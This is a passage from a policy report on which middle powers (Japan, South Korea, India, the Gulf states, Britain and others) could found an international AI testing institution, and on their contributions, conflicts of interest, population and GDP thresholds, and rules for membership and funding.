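Japan and South Korea would gain a lot from working together, since Noetra's Nvidia chips will probably contain Korean memory. But each has reason to be careful about sharing technology. In 2014 SK Hynix paid Toshiba $278 million to settle a lawsuit over stolen memory-chip secrets. Japan's 2019 chemical restrictions followed a South Korean court ruling on wartime forced labour, so a dispute about history threatened chip factories. Japan lifted them only in 2023.

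A year later, after a data leak at the messaging service Line, Japan's communications ministry told Line's operator to review its ties with Naver, the Korean company that partly owned it. Many Koreans saw this as an attempt to force Naver out. The same ministry runs the Hiroshima Process for Japan, so Korean companies may be wary of giving it confidential information.

Relations between Japan and South Korea have improved since 2023, but a founding group should not begin by asking Honda and Hyundai to pool factory data. Even federated learning would require each side to trust the other's engineers. Joint tests of an open-weight model from a third country would be much easier, because the two countries' institutes could run the same test and compare results without revealing anything about their own industries.

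### Which of the three would sign first

Singapore could lead openly, at least on incident reporting and testing methods. Its prime minister has already proposed a pilot, and it can present the work as technical help for everyone. A few specialists in Singapore can design a reporting form, but the country would soon need a larger partner to make American developers fill it in. It would probably reduce its involvement if the other founders described the group as an alliance against China.

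South Korea could become a public co-founder if the institution gave it a role it lacks in the G7. Lee's term runs until 2030, longer than many other leaders can expect to stay in office, and his government will co-chair the UN's AI talks in May 2027. Promising South Korea the headquarters or the second test site would help. The best sign of its commitment would be a budget line for joint testing, even if the amount were tiny compared with the 4.7 trillion won for a Korean frontier model.

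Japan would more likely join after the founders, because it has the closest security ties to lose and an existing process to protect. A public statement from Washington that it had no objection would do the most to change Japan's decision, and Japan would also find it easier to sign once Britain or France had. Another sudden loss of access might also change its decision, particularly if it left Japanese banks without the tools to find flaws in their own software. Until then, the founders could invite Japan's institute, which already does similar work in the international network, to take part in tests as an observer. Japan could then contribute from the start without announcing that it had joined.

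## India and the Gulf states

The candidates in Europe, North America and East Asia could supply testers, laws and chip-making tools, but nearly all of them are rich. If they founded an institution alone, other governments could fairly call it a club of rich countries. India's membership would weaken that criticism more than any other country's, and the Gulf states could contribute money and electricity.

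India and the Gulf states are harder to predict than Canada or Germany because they keep ties with rival powers. India belongs to the Quad, a partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia, and also to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China and Russia. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) joined BRICS in 2024, yet its largest AI project is a joint campus with the United States. These ties let India take a proposal to governments that would ignore it if it came from Canada. They also give India and the UAE a reason to avoid any commitment that the United States, China or Russia would dislike.

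| Measure | India | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing expertise | Low: a young institute outside the international network | Low | Low | Low |
| Compute and energy | Medium: many chips, but strained power and water | Medium: the largest sites, under American licences | Medium: cheap energy and large plans, under the same licences | Low: plenty of gas, but a late start |
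| Models and researchers | Medium: many engineers, no frontier model | Medium: open models, mostly foreign staff | Low | Low |
| Control of a chokepoint | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Money for several years | Medium: a five-year programme for domestic use | High: large funds that the rulers can commit quickly | Medium: large funds with many domestic projects to pay for | Medium: large funds, but income that depends on gas |
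| Standing to convene | High: 90 states signed its declaration, and it has co-founded a treaty organisation | Medium: hosts many meetings | Low | Medium: an experienced mediator |

### What India could contribute

India has more than 1.4 billion people, so a founding group would find it hard to represent a large share of humanity without it. Its technology-services companies employ over five million people, but many of its best AI researchers work for American companies, and the chief executives of Google and Microsoft both grew up in India.

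India's public digital systems are more unusual. More than 1.3 billion people have a number in Aadhaar, the national identity system, and Indians make over 20 billion payments a month through a shared network called UPI. A research institute in Bangalore has built an open-source identity platform that the Philippines, Morocco and Ethiopia have adopted. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes how India is applying AI to this infrastructure.

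This experience would help a testing body. AISI's staff in London can test whether a model writes dangerous code, but they have less practice checking a system that handles welfare claims in a dozen languages. A model's safeguards are often weaker in languages with little training data, and India's constitution lists 22 languages. An Indian test site could therefore do work that Britain and Japan would struggle to do themselves.

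India approved a national AI programme worth about $1.2 billion over five years in 2024. The programme pays private data centres for chips and lets start-ups and researchers use them at a subsidised price. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India, reports a target of 100,000 AI chips by the end of 2026. That would match one of the EU's larger planned gigafactories, but India's chips are spread across many data centres, which suits thousands of small users better than one large training run. The collection also warns that new data centres will strain India's water supply and power grid.

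One of the essays advises India to give up on a "sovereignty moonshot" in chips and look for bottlenecks it could ease, which would give it leverage in negotiations. The essay's example is packaging and testing CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside AI chips. The advice is sensible, but India has yet to build that leverage.

Indian models are well behind the frontier. Sarvam AI, a Bangalore start-up, launched a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026, and other Indian developers focus on small models that can run on a phone. These small models would be little use to a bank looking for software flaws, but they could suit members with slow internet connections and little money for computing.

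### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. About 600,000 people attended, including 22 heads of state or government, according to Singh and colleagues. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as signatories to the summit's declaration, dated 19 February. The list includes the United States, China, Russia, the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Kenya, but not Qatar.

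That is a wider group than any earlier summit managed. Washington and London had both refused to sign the Paris text a year before.

The declaration requires very little of its signatories. They "take note" of a charter on sharing AI resources, a platform for copying successful uses of AI, and a network of scientific institutions. In diplomatic drafting, taking note of something means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The declaration describes these projects as voluntary and sets no budget or deadline for any of them. India's own priorities suffered too, since many ended up in working groups and voluntary schemes, as Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* points out.

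On frontier risk the declaration is almost silent. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by an American think tank that studies AI policy, found no reference to frontier AI anywhere in it. Singh and colleagues counted mentions of "AI safety" in the declarations of all four summits:

| Summit | Mentions of "AI safety" | States that signed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | 15 | 28 |
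| Seoul, 2024 | 14 | 10 |
| Paris, 2025 | 6 | 58 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 0 | 90 |

(The Seoul and New Delhi figures in the last column come from the lists of signatories.)

Word counts are crude evidence, and the New Delhi declaration does have a passage on "secure and trusted AI", although it relies on voluntary measures by industry. The renaming of one proposal is better evidence. A working group at the summit suggested an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tests and tools for developing countries, which the declaration calls the "Trusted AI Commons". DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit raises India's profile in global AI landscape* describes the change as a sign of disagreement about the direction of AI governance.

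Thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Sarvam, made separate promises in New Delhi to publish anonymised figures on how people use their systems and to improve their testing in neglected languages. IAPS calls these promises a retreat from the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul. It also notes that several companies never published the safety frameworks they had promised there, so the retreat probably made less practical difference than it appears to.

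The summit showed that India can get almost everyone to support a text with no obligations. The International Solar Alliance is a better guide to whether it can found an institution. India and France launched the alliance in 2015, and it became a treaty organisation two years later. India provided the headquarters near Delhi and much of the early money. This was easier than founding an AI institution, because solar power involves no secret test results and no dispute with the United States, but it gave India experience of building a treaty organisation with France, another likely founder.

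### Joining Pax Silica the next day

India joined Pax Silica on 20 February, one day after the date on the declaration. It also signed a bilateral addendum, the "India-U.S. AI Opportunity Partnership", according to PIO TV's *India-US Ai Opportunity Partnership After India Joins Pax Silica Initiative*.

Trade helps to explain the timing of India's signing. In August 2025 the United States raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, partly to punish India for buying Russian oil. Bloomberg Government's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes the signing as further evidence that the two countries were resetting relations after a turbulent year. *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* (Roy, 2026) also connects it with the disputes over tariffs and Russian oil.

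India and the United States meant different things by sovereignty, as IAPS explains. India meant building AI capability at home. The head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that complete self-sufficiency was unrealistic and offered other countries American chips and models under local control. India still joined the American-led pact, apparently content to leave the difference unresolved.

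A founding group should expect similar treatment from India, which might well sign the group's treaty while keeping every arrangement it has with Washington. That would be no problem for a testing body that American companies find useful, but India would be an unreliable member of any coalition that had to resist American pressure.

### Why India objects to rules made by rich states

India has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty lets the five states that tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals and forbids all other members from building nuclear weapons. Indian governments of every party have called this discriminatory.

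India could see limits on AI in much the same way. For example, American and Chinese companies have already exceeded MIRI's proposed cap on training runs and learned a great deal from doing so, but an Indian company that had never reached the cap would be forbidden to exceed it. Singh and colleagues say the New Delhi agenda aims to ensure that governance frameworks "do not entrench the existing concentration of technological capability".

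Supporters of such limits can reply that a ban on training would bind American companies as well, whereas the nuclear treaty let the five powers keep their weapons. An AI system that escaped human control would also be as dangerous to Indians as to anyone else. This is a good answer on safety but a weaker one on economics, because the leaders would keep their advantage unless the agreement also gave other countries access to what they had built.

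Testing does not involve prohibiting anything, so this objection applies to it much less. But if only British, Japanese and Canadian specialists decided what counted as a dangerous result, India would have a milder version of the same complaint. *India AI Summit*, by the Indian policy institute CPPR, lists inclusion, access, economic growth and digital sovereignty as the issues India wants AI governance to address. An institution that dealt only with catastrophic risks would offer India little on any of them.

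### What India would want in return

India's nuclear history also suggests that it can accept outside inspection if it gets something valuable in return. Under a deal with the United States that other nuclear suppliers accepted in 2008, India opened 14 of its reactors to international inspection. In exchange, it could buy nuclear fuel and technology without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it had rejected. India's likely terms for an AI institution are inferred from this deal and from its agenda at the summit.

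Compute would probably be the founders' first offer to India. They could promise Indian researchers a fixed share of any computing time the institution bought. They have little to share yet, because the EU's AI gigafactories will not open before 2028, so India might prefer help with its own data centres.

India would also want access to knowledge, including the same confidential test reports as every other founder. At a panel in New Delhi, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank argued that developing countries need training before they deploy AI widely. He suggested they learn from exercises in which large technology companies attack systems to find weaknesses, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, told the same panel that standards have no effect in a country with no agency to enforce them.

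The founders can afford to train Indian testers. Forty places would cost $12 million a year, equal to one member's annual share of the budget, assuming the same full cost of $300,000 a year per specialist as for the joint testing service. The Indian testers would do useful work in return.

Allocating votes would be more difficult. India would have fewer votes than Canada if they were allocated by financial contribution, and more than all the other founders combined if they were allocated by population. A guaranteed board seat might satisfy India without giving it control. The International Atomic Energy Agency set a precedent by reserving board seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the most advanced in each region, and India has sat on its board since the agency began in 1957.

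The founders can test India's interest with little effort before they discuss any of this. They could ask its AI Safety Institute, set up in 2025, to run the next joint exercise on languages with Singapore and Japan. Lending staff and publishing the results would be stronger evidence of India's commitment than the 90 signatures on its declaration.

### Gulf capital, energy and data centres

The state investment funds of the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together hold more than $3 trillion. The three countries' rulers can commit money in weeks, because no elected parliament can block the spending. Oil and gas also give these countries cheap power for data centres, although cooling takes a lot of that power in the desert.

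The UAE is furthest ahead. Its leading AI company, G42, is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster for OpenAI and other users, on a campus in Abu Dhabi that may eventually reach five gigawatts (EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*). At that size, its capacity would be close to Britain's national target of six gigawatts. Builders had finished the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, by 8 December 2026 (Nagraj 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). By comparison, Noetra's planned site in Japan will have 140 megawatts. The Abu Dhabi buildings are not yet in full use because engineers are only now beginning to test and start up the equipment (Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*).

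G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants to sell AI services abroad, and the company has already signed an agreement with a large customer to install a supercomputer in India, using chips from the American company Cerebras (Ghosh 2026, *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants*). The UAE also develops open-weight models, of which Falcon is the best known.

Saudi Arabia's state investment fund set up an AI company, Humain, in May 2025. Humain has talked of about six gigawatts of data centres by 2034, but so far has only a small part of that. Qatar created a national AI company, Qai, in December 2025. Qai plans to invest $20 billion in computing with the Canadian investment firm Brookfield.

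Much of the Gulf's computing capacity is already promised to others. Under terms reported in May 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, but only about a fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies. A founding group could rent some of G42's share, but it could not assume that the full capacity of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would be available.

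### The American chip licences

All of this capacity depends on American permission. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips. On 10 July 2026 it went much further for the UAE, making it the first Arab state in the department's A:5 group of trusted export destinations, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026).

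The new status is less generous than it sounds. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains that the department still requires a licence for AI chips sent to the UAE, although it does not enforce that requirement for most other countries in the group. It then exempts three kinds of recipient:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
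- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Eight American companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries.

An international institution that wanted its own chips in Abu Dhabi would fall outside all three groups, so it would have to apply for a licence or ask to join the list. The US commerce secretary decides such requests within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The US government would therefore have a say over the institution's hardware before any of it was in use.

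The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires in April unless the department extends it. Under the rule, both companies are expected to become American by then, and they will have to apply again if they do not. The UAE's most important AI asset may therefore soon be American, which would make it a poor foundation for a body meant to survive another sudden loss of access. The July rule did not ease restrictions on Saudi Arabia or Qatar, so their companies still need licences.

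Critics in the United States and Europe fear that G42 could rent its new computing power to Chinese customers, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026). Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, G42 had promised to remove Chinese equipment, but customers who rent computing time over the internet are harder to spot than Huawei servers.

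### What the Iran war changed

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 brought the UAE closer to Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) lists the country's support for the American campaign as one reason for its new export-control status. The UAE has also reaffirmed a promise to match its investment at home with investment in American data centres. Having just received this reward, the UAE will be careful about joining anything Washington opposes.

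The war also showed that Gulf data centres are within range of Iranian weapons. Amazon reported in March that drone strikes had damaged its sites in the UAE and Bahrain. Qatar is also more exposed than Saudi Arabia and the UAE because its gas tankers have to pass through the Strait of Hormuz, beside Iran, while those two countries can pipe some of their oil to ports outside the strait. An institution could still rent computing power in the Gulf, but it should never keep the only running copy of a hospital system there.

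Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, sees lasting dependence as a strength. In *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, 2026), he argues that decades-long switching costs bind together countries that build on American chips, clouds and models. Israel and Qatar joined Pax Silica within 48 hours of each other, and he credits AI with achieving this where years of diplomacy had struggled. He may be right about Pax Silica, but the same switching costs would make it hard for a Gulf state to side with a middle-power institution in a dispute with Washington.

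### Whether Gulf money would compromise the institution

Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights, classes all three Gulf states as "not free". Their governments have used technology against critics. In 2016 researchers at Citizen Lab in Toronto found that someone had tried to put spyware on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, an Emirati human rights campaigner, and traced the attempt to a group probably working for the UAE. Mansoor has been in prison since 2017.

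In 2022 an American jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia, after he passed on information about users who criticised its rulers. A joint testing team would hold details of unreleased models and working jailbreaks, which are worth far more to an intelligence service than information about Twitter users. Developers that already hesitate to share such material with Britain would have good reason to refuse if Saudi officials could see it.

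The UAE and Qatar would also have conflicts of interest. MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm, has a stake in OpenAI, and Qatar's state fund invested in Anthropic in 2025, so both governments could profit if the institution gave those companies good test results. MGX also invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, using a digital currency issued by a company linked to Donald Trump's family. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that the July chip rule promised MGX's applications a favourable review, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about it. This doesn't prove that MGX got the rule in return for using the currency, but other founders might wonder whose interests an Emirati board member was protecting.

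There are still good arguments for including the Gulf states. They will soon host some of the world's largest computing sites, and an institution would learn more about what happens there with their cooperation. International bodies with technical tasks also routinely work with authoritarian members. The International Renewable Energy Agency has had its headquarters in Abu Dhabi since 2009, when the UAE outbid Germany and Austria with an offer of more than $100 million. Governments and companies rely on the agency's statistics, and few people accuse it of serving Emirati oil interests. But its work is mostly public, so an untrustworthy host could do it less harm than it could do to a laboratory with many secrets.

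The importance of Gulf money depends on what the institution does. Ten members could fund a testing service without it, and Gulf membership could damage testing most because testing depends on developers' trust. Hosting large open-weight models takes a lot of power and hardware and involves fewer secrets. The founders could therefore invite the UAE to take part in shared hosting but keep it out of confidential testing, at least at first.

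### Safeguards on money and access

If the founders accept Gulf money for the whole institution, they should cap it first. On an annual budget of $120 million, an Emirati contribution of $60 million would pay for half the staff, and the director would hesitate to publish anything that upset Abu Dhabi. A cap of 15% per state would limit each one to $18 million a year. The cap should also cover money from state funds and state-owned companies, or the UAE could give $18 million through a ministry and more through G42 and MGX. Three Gulf states at the limit would still provide 45% of the budget together, so the founders might add a joint cap of perhaps 25% for closely linked governments.

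A cap would not remove the conflict of interest when a member shares in a developer's profits. Each government should have to declare any stake in an AI developer and take no part in decisions about testing that developer's models. This rule would not single out the Gulf states, since it would also affect Canada, which plans to invest in Cohere.

The founders would also need rules about conduct. They could withhold confidential results from any state that had used spyware against journalists or recruited agents inside a technology company. Applying this test to every state would be fairer than simply dividing democracies from autocracies, but it would be uncomfortable for India. India ordered 84 internet shutdowns in 2024, more than any other democracy, according to the campaign group Access Now, and journalists there have found Pegasus spyware on their phones. The government has never said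 clearly whether it bought the software. With a strict rule, the founders might therefore lose the member they most want, so they should settle the wording with India before they publish it.

### If India stays out

India may decide that it gains more from separate deals with Washington, Abu Dhabi and Paris than from joining the institution. No other country could replace India, but three smaller candidates could each fill part of the gap.

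Brazil would bring over 200 million people, a largely renewable electricity supply and experience of chairing BRICS and the G20. Its position is at least as complicated as India's, because it signed the founding agreement of China's WAICO in July 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Kenya is a better fit for the first job because it already belongs to the international network of testing institutes and could run tests in Swahili and other African languages that the richer members lack the staff to check.

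Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and almost no AI industry, but its prime minister, Mia Mottley, is one of the most effective advocates for small states. Since 2022 she has persuaded several rich governments and lenders to let countries hit by disasters suspend debt payments. She could make the case for a new institution to governments that would distrust a British or French minister.

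## Choosing the founding group

Founders can start with governments that have already publicly called for an international body, check what each would contribute, and fill the gaps with others. Signatures are weak evidence of commitment, but two texts from late 2026 at least show who is interested and in what.

### Who signed in September and in Paris

On 21 September 2026 Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, published a joint call for tighter control of frontier AI. Støre recruited signatories partly by text message. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, report that Mark Carney replied within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) first listed 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European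 Commission, and a 21st country had joined by the next day.

The leaders made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
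3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain levels of capability.

News coverage made the leaders' call sound firmer than it was. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP report, said they had urged "binding safety measures", but the call does not use the word "binding". The leaders wanted mandatory testing but did not say who would require it. Stubb went a little further in the President of the Republic of Finland's press release *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), encouraging UN members to act to create such institutions.

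France did not sign the September call, but it gathered signatures for its own text in Paris on 9 November. The six original signatories included Canada and the Netherlands. A longer list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

| Signed | Candidates | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts | Canada, the Netherlands | Finland, Norway, Bahrain |
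| September only | Germany, the European Commission, Singapore, the UAE, Kenya | Australia, Spain, South Africa, Türkiye and seven others on the first list |
| Paris only | Britain, France, Japan | Sierra Leone |
| Neither | South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Brazil, Barbados | |

The split matters because only one of the two texts mentions founding a testing institution. The Paris signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository that could hold test methods and results, and early-warning systems. As for new institutions, they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents. Britain, France and Japan would be very useful to a testing institution, but none of them has signed the text that mentions founding one.

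Their reasons are unclear. France may have wanted to lead its own initiative. The Paris text credits Japan's Hiroshima process, which would have made it easier for Japan to sign. In Britain, campaigners or politicians could point out that Andy Burnham is not on the list even though, as Stanciuc notes, he said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement through the G20.

On 30 November, Burnham said he was opening up the expertise of AISI, Britain's testing institute, to other countries, which is more useful than a signature. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest budget also put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The government did not say how much of this would go to testing. Burnham also wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact"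 on AI safety. The compact would not by itself create an organisation, but a country that shares its testing expertise has already accepted part of what a joint institution would require of its members.

The companies' promises in Paris would help less. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral agreed to support independent evaluation where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". That wording lets them keep working with the institutes they already know and gives a new body no right of access. Google and Meta are not among the signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth, which is true where access is concerned.

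South Korea is the most surprising absence from both texts, since it wants to host international AI bodies. It may have stayed out because it will co-chair the UN's AI talks in May 2027. The founders should ask South Korea whether it is interested rather than assume either way.

### How many founders

A small group can agree faster and ask more of its members. Suppose each government has a 90% chance of accepting a draft and decides independently. Six governments would all accept it 53% of the time, but twenty would only 12% of the time. Real governments influence one another and negotiate changes, so the odds are better, but the changes usually weaken the text. India, for example, got 90 states to sign the New Delhi declaration by asking almost nothing of them.

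A small group is also better suited to confidential work. Each additional member that receives a report on an unreleased model adds another place it could leak from, and developers will judge the group's security by its least careful member.

A large founding group has more money and more influence. If members split a budget of $120 million a year equally, each would pay $20 million in a group of six and $6 million in a group of twenty. Developers would also gain more from a test that twenty governments accept than from one that six accept. A small group of rich states would write rules that other countries could only accept or reject later, which is how India sees the nuclear non-proliferation regime.

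The founders can avoid some of this trade-off by giving members different roles. They need a technical lead, a host, some reliable funders, and at least one state that developing countries trust to speak for their needs. Different states should hold these roles, because a country that supplied the director's office, the laboratory and most of the money would effectively control the institution.

Britain is the obvious technical lead, and Canada could host the secretariat. Germany and Norway both have the money for a commitment lasting several years, and Norway's state investment fund holds about $2 trillion. Germany would have to consider which powers it has delegated to the EU, but Norway would not. Britain and Norway already plan to share testing practices between their institutes, although the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*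 (2026) creates no legal obligations. Singapore could represent small states, and Kenya could bring in other African governments.

### Who would meet the 20% threshold

An institution that tried to restrict superintelligence would need members with a far larger share of the world's economy and population. The middle-power treaty proposed by Alfour, Miotti and colleagues would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. The figures below show which states' membership would determine whether a group could meet both conditions. The GDP figures are 2025 estimates at market exchange rates from the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 *World Economic Outlook*. The population figures are the United Nations' 2024 projections for 2025, with the EU rounded to 450 million.

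| | GDP, trillions of dollars | Population, millions |
|---|---|---|
| World | 117.17 | 8,232 |
| EU | 21.10 | 450 |
| of which Germany | 5.01 | 84 |
| of which France | 3.36 | 67 |
| Japan | 4.28 | 123 |
| India | 4.13 | 1,464 |
| UK | 3.96 | 70 |
| Canada | 2.28 | 40 |
| South Korea | 1.86 | 52 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.27 | 35 |
| Singapore | 0.57 | 6 |
| UAE | 0.57 | 11 |
| Qatar | 0.22 | 3 |

A group therefore needs a combined GDP of about $23.4 trillion and a population of about 1.646 billion. Group A consists of the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Its combined GDP is $34.05 trillion, or 29.1% of the world total, but its population is only 741 million. Group B adds India to Group A. Group C consists of France, Germany, Britain, the four Asian candidates (including India) and the three Gulf states. It excludes Canada and the rest of the EU.

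| Group | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Result | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.1% | 9.0% | Fails on population | India, by staying out |
| B | 32.6% | 26.8% | Meets both | India on population, the EU on GDP |
| C | 21.5% | 23.3% | Meets both, narrowly on GDP | India on both |

Group A is about 905 million people short. Only India or China could close that gap alone. Without either of them, the group would need at least four more states, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil. Adding more rich countries would barely help, since Australia and Norway together have about 33 million people.

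Group B could lose any member except India or the EU and still meet both conditions. Group C is much more fragile. It clears the GDP condition by only $1.8 trillion, so it would fall below 20% if any one of Germany, Japan, India, Britain, France or South Korea left, or if the three Gulf states left together. A fall in the euro, yen and pound might have the same effect. Adding Canada would more than double the margin. Adjusting GDP for price differences between countries changes the shares but not the results for any of the three groups.

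Whether a founding group meets the proposal's threshold always depends on India, one of the candidates least likely to accept limits on AI. Middle powers together appear to have enough people and money, but nearly two-thirds of Group B's population lives in India. The 20 countries on the first September list fall far short, with about 15% of world GDP and 6% of world population, not counting the rest of the EU.

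The threshold is also a poor measure of leverage over AI. Group C meets both conditions without the Netherlands, so the treaty would not cover ASML's lithography machines, though Germany could still restrict the mirrors and lasers inside them. Group A includes the Netherlands but does not meet the threshold. A treaty that depends on chip controls should probably name the supplier states whose membership it requires, in addition to setting a threshold.

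### The same groups as a testing body

A testing body needs staff who can find out what a model does and who have developers' trust. The grades below use the same scale as the country assessments.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the international testing network | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Testing expertise | High | High | High |
| Legal power over developers | Medium: the EU's AI Act, with limits | Medium: the same | Low: the European Commission has no seat |
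| Range of languages and uses | Medium | High | High |
| Developers' trust | High | Medium | Low |
| Ease of agreement | Medium | Low | Low |

Group A does not meet the threshold but would make the best testing body. India would widen the range of languages and public services the team could test, but it would complicate the rules on spyware and confidentiality. The founders could bring India into joint exercises immediately and settle those rules before sharing secret results.

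Group C is the worst choice for testing, even though it meets the treaty threshold. It includes three Gulf states whose access would worry developers, and it leaves out Canada and the European Commission.

All three groups get a high grade for expertise because each includes Britain. If Britain left, the grade would fall to medium, since France, Japan, South Korea and Singapore have capable institutes but much less experience with unreleased frontier models. Britain is as important to the testing body as India is to the treaty, but Britain is much more willing to take part than India.

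Even Group A is larger than a founding group needs to be. The EU would need authorisation from its member governments, and Japan will probably wait for others. Seven states could start sooner: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Norway, Singapore and Kenya. The eighth place could go to South Korea or Australia. South Korea has more to offer, including strong models with public weights. Australia has shown more interest, having signed the September call and joined the testing network. It has also had an American AI agent inside a government database.

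With South Korea, these eight have under 5% of the world's population. That share would be too small for them to found the superintelligence treaty, but it hardly matters for testing. The Netherlands and Finland should be among the next to join because they signed both texts. The founders should keep places open for Japan, India and the EU, and invite their specialists to take part in the meantime.

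### Rules for later members

The founders should publish the conditions for joining before they sign anything. If they wait until the first applicant appears, every condition will look like a judgment on that country. Newcomers who meet the conditions should get the same rights as founders, because permanent privileges for the original eight would repeat the arrangement India has objected to for more than fifty years.

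Each applicant should bring something the institution can use, such as testers, money, secure premises or knowledge of a language that the existing team lacks. A poor country could qualify by lending two specialists, but political support alone would not be enough, even from a rich country.

The founders should decide who can see confidential reports separately from who can join. Any state that accepts the rules on reporting incidents could join the alert system, receive training and use the published results. To see confidential reports, it would also have to vet its staff, protect the material by law and pass an inspection. Kenya or Singapore could then bring in dozens of governments without making developers nervous about leaks. The founders would have to meet the same security conditions, which might take some of them a year or more.

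Admitting members by a two-thirds vote would work better than requiring unanimity, because no single founder could keep an applicant out. Japan and South Korea, for example, have enough old disputes that either might be tempted to block the other. The vote should cover only whether the applicant meets the published conditions, so that members can't use it to pursue a trade dispute.

The institution should also admit confidential members slowly, perhaps two a year, because it has to inspect each one. Governments could join the alert system as soon as they wanted to.

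### Signs of a badly chosen group

The easiest way to check a proposed group is to consider what would stop working if each member left. If all serious testing would end without Britain, the institution depends on Britain's AISI and is international only in name. The eight states above would depend on Britain almost this much at first. France, Singapore and either South Korea or Australia should therefore each put testers on the joint team from the start, and at least one of them should be able to run a full evaluation alone by the third year.

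A group in which nobody can do the work would be worse. This could easily happen if the founders invited every state that signed the September call, because most of them have never tested a frontier model. The founders should ask each government to name the specialists it will lend and say when they can start. A government that can only promise to build capacity should begin as a trainee, regardless of any commitments its prime minister has signed.

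Funding can reveal a similar problem. A limit on each member's share of the budget, like the 15% cap suggested for Gulf contributions, only works if there are enough contributors. Six members paying 15% each would cover 90% of the budget. Among the eight proposed founders, Kenya could pay only a token amount, so the other seven, including Singapore, would all have to pay close to the maximum. The founders might begin with a cap of 20% and lower it as members join. If one state still had to pay half the budget, the founders would have too few committed members to start a permanent institution.

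Dependence on Washington is harder to spot because every plausible member has some. The danger is greatest if all the institution's access to closed models comes through Britain's agreements with American companies, and all its secure communications go through the Five Eyes. A single American order could then stop most of the institution's work, as the June order would have. Including France, Singapore and Kenya would not restore access to closed models, but a team with its own computers and secure channels could still test open-weight ones.

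## Legal form, money and voting rules that last

Even a well-chosen group could found an institution that weakens once its first leaders leave office. Whether it lasts depends heavily on the founders' written rules on funding, voting and withdrawal. Middle powers have agreed on such rules before, both with a great power taking part and after one had refused or left.

| Institution | Founders | Agreed | Threshold and start | Result |
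|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, a particle-physics laboratory | Twelve European states | 1953 | Seven ratifications, including Switzerland's, covering 75% of the budget; September 1954 | 25 members and about CHF 1.2 billion a year |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The United States, uranium suppliers and others, joined by the Soviet Union | 1956 | 18 ratifications, including three of five named powers; July 1957 | Inspects nuclear sites worldwide |
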